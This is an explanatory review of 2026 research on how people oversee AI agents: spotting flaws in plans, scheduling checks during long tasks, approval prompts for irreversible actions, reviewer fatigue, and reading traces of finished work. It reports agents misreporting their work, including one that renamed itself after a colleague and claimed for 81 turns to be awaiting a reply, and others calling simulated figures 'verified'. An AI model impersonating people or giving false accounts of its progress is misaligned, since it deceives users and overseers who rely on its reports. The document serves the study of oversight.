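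In another pair of plans, one told people to look for the director Andrew Stanton's "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second, but five of those who followed it searched for that phrase and reached the page for *John Carter*, which did not help. Everyone who followed the first plan answered correctly, compared with 67% of those who followed the second.

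Some errors were visible before anyone started. In one maths problem, every participant preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. A person could have found the error by working through the plan, but they would have had to do most of the task before choosing a plan.

A correct plan can also be easy to carry out badly. In one question, people had to work out how many three-point baskets a basketball player averaged per game. She scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets per game. Most people preferred a plan that used her total for all 15 games. That plan leaves 135 points from three-point baskets, which makes 45 baskets, or three per game. The other plan started by dividing 345 by 15, which kept the later numbers small. Only 30% of people who followed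 the preferred plan got the right answer, compared with 100% for the other plan. The paper's summary of the preferred plan leaves out the step from 135 points to 45 baskets, which suggests that this step is easy to miss.

The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and by a GPT-4o agent, using the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. He and colleagues found something similar with their agent. Of 717 tasks in which it had a top-rated plan, 235 (33%) still ended with the wrong result, almost always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action.

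### What a reader can and can't find

The four studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. They do show that the information needed to find an error varies widely.

| Fault | Example | What a reviewer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a written requirement | Room costs $384 with a limit of $360 | The plan and the request | Named in 38% of faulty replies, or 23% if the assistant had asked about that part |
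| Doesn't suit the software | Two transactions in one step | Knowledge of how the agent reads plans | Correct result in 10% to 13% of cases after editing |
| Contradicts a source | Factual error in the pilot | The source | Found by 1 of 21 people |
| Appears in execution | Agent picks the wrong itinerary | A view of what the agent does | Correct result in 22% to 23% of cases with supervision |

People miss many errors even when they have all the information needed to find them, so giving them more won't always help. For written requirements, the difficulty seems to be remembering to compare each one with the plan. Software can make this comparison more reliably if someone has stated the rules correctly. A question about a specific requirement, such as "What does the room cost with fees?", might also help, but the clarifying and what-if questions were not of this kind.

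Outside facts, such as the hotel's desk hours in the €325 business trip, are harder to check because the reviewer first has to realise that one is missing. Asking what each booking assumes is a promising way to find such gaps, but the evidence for it is still weak. The flaws in the writing tasks did not depend on facts that participants had to look up.

For faults that appear in execution, He and colleagues suggest a trial run, in which the agent simulates the whole task and the user then decides whether to change the plan or supervise particular actions. A trial run of the Japan trip would have shown the user the wrong itinerary before the agent booked any hotels. She would still have had to compare it with her request, which named seven sights and a date for one of them. A trial run also can't reproduce everything that might happen later, so some checks have to wait until execution.

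## When should a user check during a long task?

Once an AI agent starts carrying out a plan, its user can check the work after every step, every few steps or only at the end. Frequent checks take attention and, on an easy task, can take longer than the user would need to do the work herself. A single check at the end takes less attention, but an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it, which the agent must then redo.

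### An illustration with twelve steps

Suppose an agent has to complete twelve one-minute steps and gets each step wrong 5% of the time. Each check takes the user half a minute. If she finds an error, the agent repeats all the steps since the previous check, as many times as it takes to get them all right. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off between time spent checking and time spent repeating steps.

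With a check every *k* steps, the task has 12/*k* blocks. One attempt at a block, including the check, takes *k* + 0.5 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.95ᵏ, so a block needs 1/0.95ᵏ attempts on average. The expected time for the whole task is

(12/*k*)(*k* + 0.5)/0.95ᵏ

| Steps between checks | Expected total time | Part of it spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9 min | 6.3 min |
| 2 | 16.6 min | 3.3 min |
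| 3 | 16.3 min | 2.3 min |
| 4 | 16.6 min | 1.8 min |
| 6 | 17.7 min | 1.4 min |
| 12 | 23.1 min | 0.9 min |

Checking every three steps is fastest, but every two or four steps is almost as good, so the user needs only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the agent made errors in 1% of steps, the best of the intervals compared would be six steps, and at 10% it would be two.

The last column supports the opposite conclusion. A user who can do something else while the agent works may not mind the wait, and a single check at the end takes the least of her own time. The formula also omits the disruption of calling her back from other work, so it understates the burden of frequent checks.

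The calculation assumes that checks find every fault, that errors are independent, and that the agent can undo and repeat any step. If the user instead notices only 70% of faulty blocks, an error remains in about 18% of finished tasks with checks every three steps, and in about 20% with one check at the end. Frequent checks therefore mostly save rework and do little to make up for careless checking. Errors are not independent when the agent has misunderstood the request, because it will make the same mistake each time it repeats the block unless the user also corrects the instruction.

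### Finding the first wrong step

People don't usually make an agent repeat everything. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks: booking travel, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others.

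Users mostly followed the same cycle. They compared the result with what they wanted (confirmation) and, if it looked wrong, went through the record from the beginning to find the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent what to change (correction) and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards (redoing). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis and 33 included correction.

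The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In one case, the agent's choice was listed as 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who skimmed the list would have found nothing wrong. Participants missed an error in five trials. Two involved hotels, where a slightly more expensive room with better transport wasn't clearly a mistake. The other three were in Overcooked, where people saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

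Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. Being free to interrupt at any time didn't solve the problem for most of them, because they still didn't know when to check.

Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a model that chooses the checkpoints. Let *i* be the last step the user has confirmed and *j* the step at which she will check next. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

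*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time to confirm the result at step *j*, and *V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given confirmed step. The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* where the first error could be. *D* is the time to inspect the steps up to *m*, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. If the steps have success probabilities *p*, the chance that the first error is at *m* is the product of the probabilities for the steps before it, multiplied by 1 − *p*ₘ. A program works backwards from the last step and, at each point, chooses the next checkpoint that gives the smallest *T*.

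Unlike the twelve-step illustration, this model assumes that correct work before the first error is kept. It also allows some steps to be riskier than others. In a five-step example where the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the rest 85% to 90%, a user who has confirmed step 2 should check again after step 3 and then after step 5. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step when the agent is right 70% of the time or less, and only one check, at the end, when it is right 99% of the time.

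The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions. Zhou and colleagues simulated many schedules with randomly placed checks, running each 5,000 times. The best of these had the same number of checks as the model's schedule and was only slightly slower. A user who knows roughly how often to check could probably get most of the benefit without calculating the schedule.

### Checking on the way or at the end

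Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university. A simulated agent did three kinds of task, with success rates and speeds fixed in advance. Each participant did each kind twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The content differed between the two, but the error was in the same place.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by checking on the way |
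|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Checking during the task cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). Participants made more checks, but each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. Participants also spent less time on diagnosis, and the agent spent less time redoing work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

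The time saved by intermediate checks depended almost entirely on where the error was. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error was early and by about 2% when it was in the middle. When the error was late, they added 4.5% to the time, because the user had already spent time confirming correct steps.

The comparison covers only runs with one error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. Other runs would have several errors. For about 78% of the measured time, the agent was working while the participant waited, so the result mainly applies to people who sit and watch. The published results include times and preferences but not how often people missed the error, so they don't show whether checking during a run helps people notice mistakes.

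Participants were poor judges of when to check. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the agent often failed at it. The model scheduled more checks for shopping, which may annoy users who consider it easy.

### Steps the agent can't undo

A user who picks the schedule that takes the least time is assuming that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. Suppose step 7 of the twelve-step task is a payment that the agent can't take back. If the user checks after every third step, the first six steps have been checked before the agent pays, so there is a 5% chance that the payment is wrong, and the next check comes two steps later. If the user checks only at the end, there is a 30% chance that the payment or a step before it is wrong (1 − 0.95⁷).

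The agent can prepare the payment and wait for approval before sending it. The user then checks after steps 3 and 6, approves the payment details, and checks again after steps 10 and 12. If the approval also takes half a minute, the expected total is 16.6 minutes, about 16 seconds longer than the fastest schedule. By the rule for valuing a single check, the approval is worth the extra time unless the payment is tiny. This is true even for a very reliable agent, because a lower error rate doesn't reduce the size of the loss.

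Zhou and colleagues leave such compulsory checks to future work, but some products already have them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

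Such confirmations work only if people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with file-handling agents. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision. Asking about fewer actions, and describing what each would change, should make the important prompts easier to notice.

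### Checking declines over time

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people did not check equally carefully throughout a long session, although any fixed schedule of checks assumes they will. In the study, 13 people at an industry research lab used a planning tool in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. The tool showed plans as diagrams, with each step assigned to a specialised AI agent. Participants received eight plans that could contain errors, and had to repair them and produce correct answers to questions such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books.

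Participants rated their habit of verifying a language model's information at 5.31 out of 7 on average, and their trust in such information at 3.62. Early in the session, they often recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results. In the second half, they did this less and accepted results that looked plausible. The researchers attribute the change to fatigue and the rush to finish.

The finding that people checked less comes from observation, without a count of checks per task, so it doesn't show how large the decline was. The paper also reports that trust rose to 5.54, but this figure measures trust in the tool to merge and split steps appropriately on its own. People may trust an assistant to split a step and still doubt its facts, so the evidence that checking declined is better than the evidence that growing trust caused the decline.

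The way users corrected a plan also affected how much they had to check again. If they asked the language model to rewrite the whole plan, they had to look for unwanted changes throughout it, which one participant compared to rolling dice. Rewriting only selected steps left the others unchanged, but the new steps didn't always fit with them. In a separate test on maths problems, plans gave the right answer 84% of the time after a complete rewrite and 55% after a rewrite of selected steps. A plan therefore needs another check after any correction, including a small one, which can be less reliable than a complete rewrite.

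*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline over a longer period. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality. The agents may have improved, which would have given reviewers good reason to approve more changes.

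In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described repeated success as a reason to check less, which can be sensible. But some also kept approving actions and asking for fixes while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes under time pressure. A record of approvals therefore doesn't show whether a user checked carefully.

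If a user's attention fades, she can accept more errors even though she checks just as often. In the twelve-step illustration with checks every three steps, suppose she notices 90% of faulty blocks at first and 50% later. The chance that a block she accepts contains an error rises from 1.6% to 7.7%. If one step matters most, a schedule with fewer checks might leave her more attentive when she reaches it, but none of these studies tested this.

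The Singapore report cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble. Interrupting more often doesn't necessarily mean they interrupted at the right moments.

### What counts as one step

Users also need steps they can judge. An agent may record a hundred clicks, most of which mean nothing alone, or present an entire analysis as a single step. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first gave eight people an Excel tool that paused after each step, described it in plain language and highlighted the cells it had changed. They liked following the work, but had five difficulties:

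- They couldn't ask why the agent had chosen one method over another.
- The highlighted cells showed new values but not the calculations behind them.
- They hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict what would happen to later ones.
- They found it hard to state all their requirements at the start.
- They often didn't know what to question.

Users found very small steps tedious and large ones hard to interpret. The redesigned tool, Pista, pauses only when the agent changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula behind a change, so users can check one formula instead of the 500 cells it fills. They can also ask about a step or edit it. If an edit affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and keeps the original for comparison. It also suggests questions and lists requirements for users to confirm before the work starts.

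Sabouri and colleagues compared Pista with the same agent without these features. Sixteen people did one financial task with each version, and each task had five requirements.

| | Pista | Agent without the features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a prompt | 12.9 words | 27.6 words |
| Points in participants' explanations of the work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

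Participants gave significantly fuller explanations of what the agent had done (p = 0.015), and wrote significantly shorter prompts because they could correct one step without restating the task. They also felt more in control. But they met barely more of the requirements, and the paper reports no significant difference in the number of problems detected, a count that includes problems the tool pointed out. Several participants named errors they thought they would otherwise have missed. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of how many planted errors participants found.

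Understanding the steps may even have led some participants to check less. One trusted Pista more and so felt less need to be thorough. That would be reasonable if the steps had given good grounds for trust, but about half the requirements were unmet, so there were still many problems to find.

### When interrupting is premature

Agents often correct their own mistakes, although the model by Zhou and colleagues assumes that every state after a mistake is wrong until the user steps in. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents working on websites and desktop software and found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents corrected without outside help. In one case, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the site three steps after that.

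| | Desktop and browser tasks | Web-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent corrected | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to correct them | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The two columns involve different agents as well as different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that websites are harder. Among the desktop agents, the share of corrected errors ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

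A user who interrupts as soon as she sees an error will often spend time on something the agent was about to fix. On the desktop tasks, a new error had a 54.8% chance of being corrected without help. At least half of these corrections took no more than two steps, so an error that lasts longer has at most about a 38% chance of being corrected without help. For reversible work, a reasonable habit would be to note the error, let the agent take two more steps, and interrupt if the error is still there.

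Self-correction also lengthens the best interval between scheduled checks. If the agent corrected half its errors in the twelve-step illustration before the next check, the effective error rate would be about 2.5% per step, and the best interval would grow from three steps to four. This ignores the time the agent spends correcting itself, so the real change would be smaller.

A user who waits for an agent to correct itself may wait too long, since one remaining error can make the task fail even after the agent has fixed several others. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected all their errors, 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some, and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. Easier tasks may have made both correction and completion more likely, so the figures don't show how much each correction helped.

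Duan and colleagues also built a program to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. The program identified 59% to 75% of the errors that went uncorrected, depending on the agent, and about seven in ten of its warnings were right. It could help a user decide where to look, but a user who relied on it alone would miss many uncorrected errors. The study didn't test any interventions, so it can't show whether stepping in would have helped.

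*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when automatic interventions do more good than harm. Suppose a share *p* of runs would fail without intervention, and intervening rescues a share *r* of these but spoils a share *d* of the runs that would have succeeded. Intervening helps overall only if *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*, or equivalently *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). For example, if intervening rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of successful ones, it helps overall only when more than 25% of runs would fail.

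When the agent usually succeeded, most of the harm came from interventions in the first steps. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that checks save the most time when errors come early, because a user can check a step and let the agent continue, whereas these interventions altered the run. Users should therefore check early but be slower to intervene, except before an action such as sending an email, when the agent may notice a wrong address only after sending the message.

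## Do people find the errors in a record of finished work?

Many users would rather give an agent a task, do something else and come back to a finished result than watch it work. The trace is then their main evidence of what the agent did. In experiments on this kind of review, people missed between about a third and three fifths of the wrong results. Better displays made checking faster and people more confident, but did not clearly help them find more errors.

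### What a trace contains

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace begins with the user's request and the agent's plan. Under each planned step, it lists every action with the agent's reason for it, then summarizes those actions. Screenshots taken at regular intervals show the browser, and the trace ends with the final answer.

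Much of the record of a finished task doesn't help a reader check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the records of 96 web tasks, in which agents took 12 steps and visited five pages on average. Two researchers marked the steps that a reader would need in order to trace or verify the answer. Only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages were needed. In the other steps, the agent was loading home pages, scrolling, failing to click something or following a search that it later abandoned. The marking took about 20 hours, or 12 minutes per record.

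Readers can't skip the useless steps in a record because they can't tell which steps are useless until they have read them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an extreme case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The two entries that explain the failure are easy to miss among dozens that add nothing new.

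### Reviewing three tasks at once

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to do three tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits.

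Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. So the ten failures include errors that people noticed but couldn't fix, as well as errors they missed.

The calculation also depended on choices that the request didn't mention. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different solutions, such as using the average price or only weekend prices. The agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants found out, one because the system flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

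In the other two tasks, reading the text carefully would not always have revealed the error. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. In a search for tuna appetisers, the agent usually went wrong by not scrolling down to a section whose heading was already visible, so a list of its actions could not show the recipes it missed.

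Participants also knowingly accepted some problems. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that one of six recipes was missing and thought five were "probably good enough", which may be sensible for someone who wants ideas for dinner.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

The second study tested three summaries of finished runs by an agent that used GPT-4o. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

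- A flowchart showed the main actions in order.
- A cited answer explained the result in a short text, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions that had affected the answer.

For a Friday train fare, for example, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. For a museum membership, an assumption might be that the family wouldn't bring guests. With all three summaries, participants could open highlighted screenshots and the original trace.

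Each participant judged two wrong outputs and one right output with each summary. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to the counts below.

| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Cited answer | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

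The ranking is only suggestive because each type of summary came with its own three tasks. If the two errors in the flowchart tasks happened to be harder to find, flowcharts would look worse than they are. The scoring also differed. Participants could answer that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for both wrong outputs shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries.

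None of the summaries made checking clearly faster than doing the work. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand, and the averages were between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes. The reviews took between 6.5 and 8.7 minutes, although this included thinking aloud and writing down reasons. The estimates may also be too low, since the highest option was "10+" minutes.

### When a reasonable process hides a wrong result

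Participants who accepted a wrong output most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this reason at least once. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A sensible process doesn't guarantee a right answer, because an agent can still carry out one step badly. For example, it can find the right table and copy a number from the wrong row. The agent in the plan-editing experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju often failed in this way. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks sensible in 95% of the runs with right answers and 80% of those with wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%.

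Participants also treated the presence of evidence as proof. Some accepted a wrong output because the summary showed support for every criterion they could think of, and some didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites similar findings from other settings, in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

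A controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests why those shortcuts are risky. In programming tasks with a coding agent, 36 people reviewed code that was correct, code that visibly failed, and code with a defect that passed the available checks. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

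People also use the process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve the problem. One participant in the study of summaries rejected a list of hikes supposedly recommended by at least three people with children, because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. An outline of the process shows when a step is missing, but usually not when a step was done badly.

People also had trouble following the work when they couldn't see the process. One said that the specification left the context "very torn apart", and participants opened the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited answer. Another pointed out that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see when citations present the steps out of order. People did best with the specification but also took the longest with it, perhaps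 because they had to reconstruct what had happened. That extra work may have helped them, but the study can't show whether it did.

A diagram of the process may still be better than no diagram. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a finished run into an editable graph of the agent's operations and the data that passed between them. In the study, 20 regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained errors, some from the prompt and some from the agent. They understood the runs better and found more errors with the graph than with the prompt alone. Flowcharts did poorly in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, but the two results are compatible because that study compared flowcharts with other summaries. The users who succeeded in Wu and colleagues' study had mostly compared several sources of evidence, so the graph seems to have guided them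 to what to check.

### Adding requirements and assumptions to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

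Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs by an agent that used GPT-5. They reviewed four with the new interface and four with a version of the standard trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per task and could use a browser freely.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), then reduced slightly to correct for a small sample. For example, when people recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −41/62, which the correction brings to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

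| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (about −1.5 to 0.1) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new interface did not improve error detection in this sample. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy differed slightly only because they rejected two right answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface.

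The sample is small, so the estimates are imprecise. The interval for accuracy ranges from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study could have missed a useful improvement. The interval for time includes zero, so the faster detection could be due to chance, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because the calculations treat judgements from the same person as independent.

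The rise in confidence is still worrying, because it was largest when people accepted a wrong answer. The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a tick. One participant relied on the checklist instead of the process, concluding that the result was correct because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

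Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to verify. For example, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, and some missed an error elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic would not show whether the agent had started with the wrong ticket price.

The list of assumptions may be more useful in ordinary life than it was in the study. Magentic-UI calculated prices for the Seattle Children's Museum as if the user lived in Washington State, but did not do so for the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box. A real user knows where she lives and can correct this at once, whereas participants were judging somebody else's request. But the list helps only if it includes the assumption that matters, and software would have to write it without the researchers' help.

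Letting participants use a browser freely may also have hidden a benefit of one interface over the other, because many participants redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

### Showing only the pages that matter

*HANSEL* is a system that tries to shorten the trace without replacing it with a summary. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the agent's log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
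2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into pages.
3. It gives GPT-5.4 the request, the final answer and the grouped steps. The model selects the pages that led to the answer and the relevant details on them, such as a price or a filter.
4. It reopens those pages, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the details in red.

The user can then work with the live page. In one example, the user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in Highland Park. The user could change the location without redoing the agent's other settings.

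Zhang and colleagues tested the selection on their 96 records, 22 from AssistantBench (research questions) and 74 from Online-Mind2Web (website tasks). The system selected 227 of the 497 pages, and the researchers had marked 80.2% of those 227 as evidence. The selection included 86.3% of the 211 pages marked as evidence, so it left out 29 pages that a reader needed.

In the user study, 14 people from a university each worked on eight tasks, four with *HANSEL* and four with an interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces also included the step-by-step record. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer themselves, which is harder than recognising an error.

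| | Source links | *HANSEL* |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct submissions | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant (p < .001), but the difference in accuracy was not (p = .29). When the agent's answer was wrong, people made 19 correct submissions out of 28 in one condition and 17 out of 28 in the other. The evidence for a gain in speed is stronger than in the study of Magentic-UI, and the recordings show where the gain came from. People often repeated the agent's searches in a separate browser when they had source links, but they completed half of their correct reviews without leaving the interface when they used *HANSEL*.

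As with the requirement lists, confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions before accepting the answer. A researcher was present and had told everyone to submit correct answers, so people may check less outside the study.

An empty selection can also be informative. When an agent was asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, it answered from what it called "domain knowledge". *HANSEL* would have no page to show for this, so the user could see that nothing supported the answer. Pages that do support an answer are less conclusive, because the agent may still have overlooked a better option, such as a cheaper apartment. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study likewise complained that they could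 check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

### How often the record contradicts the result

A record can help a reviewer only if it contains some sign of the error. Wang and colleagues looked for one in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent AI systems, mostly working on research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

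Wang and colleagues studied the agents' failures and did not test human reviewers. Their result shows that the record often contained a contradiction, but not whether a reader would have noticed it. In the other 28% of runs, the record contained no contradiction, so even a perfect reader would have needed an outside source to find the error.

The figures also depend on labels that the language model Claude assigned after reading each record, and no human has yet checked a sample of them. Claude knew that each run had failed and was looking for the cause, which makes a contradiction easier to recognise. The study included no successful runs, which may also contain apparent contradictions. If they do, a reviewer who rejected every run with an apparent contradiction would also reject good work.

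On the research questions, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, which would be about step 6 of a 33-step run. The visible failure came much later. A reviewer who reads only the last few steps will usually see the agents working carefully from a false premise.

Signs of self-correction can also mislead a reader. In 34 runs, the agents responded to trouble, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but none of these responses fully removed the underlying error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't conflict with Duan and colleagues' finding that agents correct many of their mistakes. But a reader who sees "replanning" in a trace should check whether the agent has dropped the false belief.

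In some runs, the final answer had no connection to the work recorded before it. Wang and colleagues searched 58 records from a system called Magentic-One and found 26 in which a content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The count doesn't depend on Claude's labels because it came from a simple text search. A reviewer could catch such a case by looking for the step where the agent reached its answer.

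These findings also point to a weakness in how *HANSEL* selects evidence. It prompts the language model to follow the path that led to the answer and discard abandoned plans, so it may leave out a contradicting page that the agent saw and moved on from. A display could instead search the whole trace for evidence that conflicts with the answer and show it beside the supporting evidence. Claude judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have reached 74% of the failures, but Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with such a checker.
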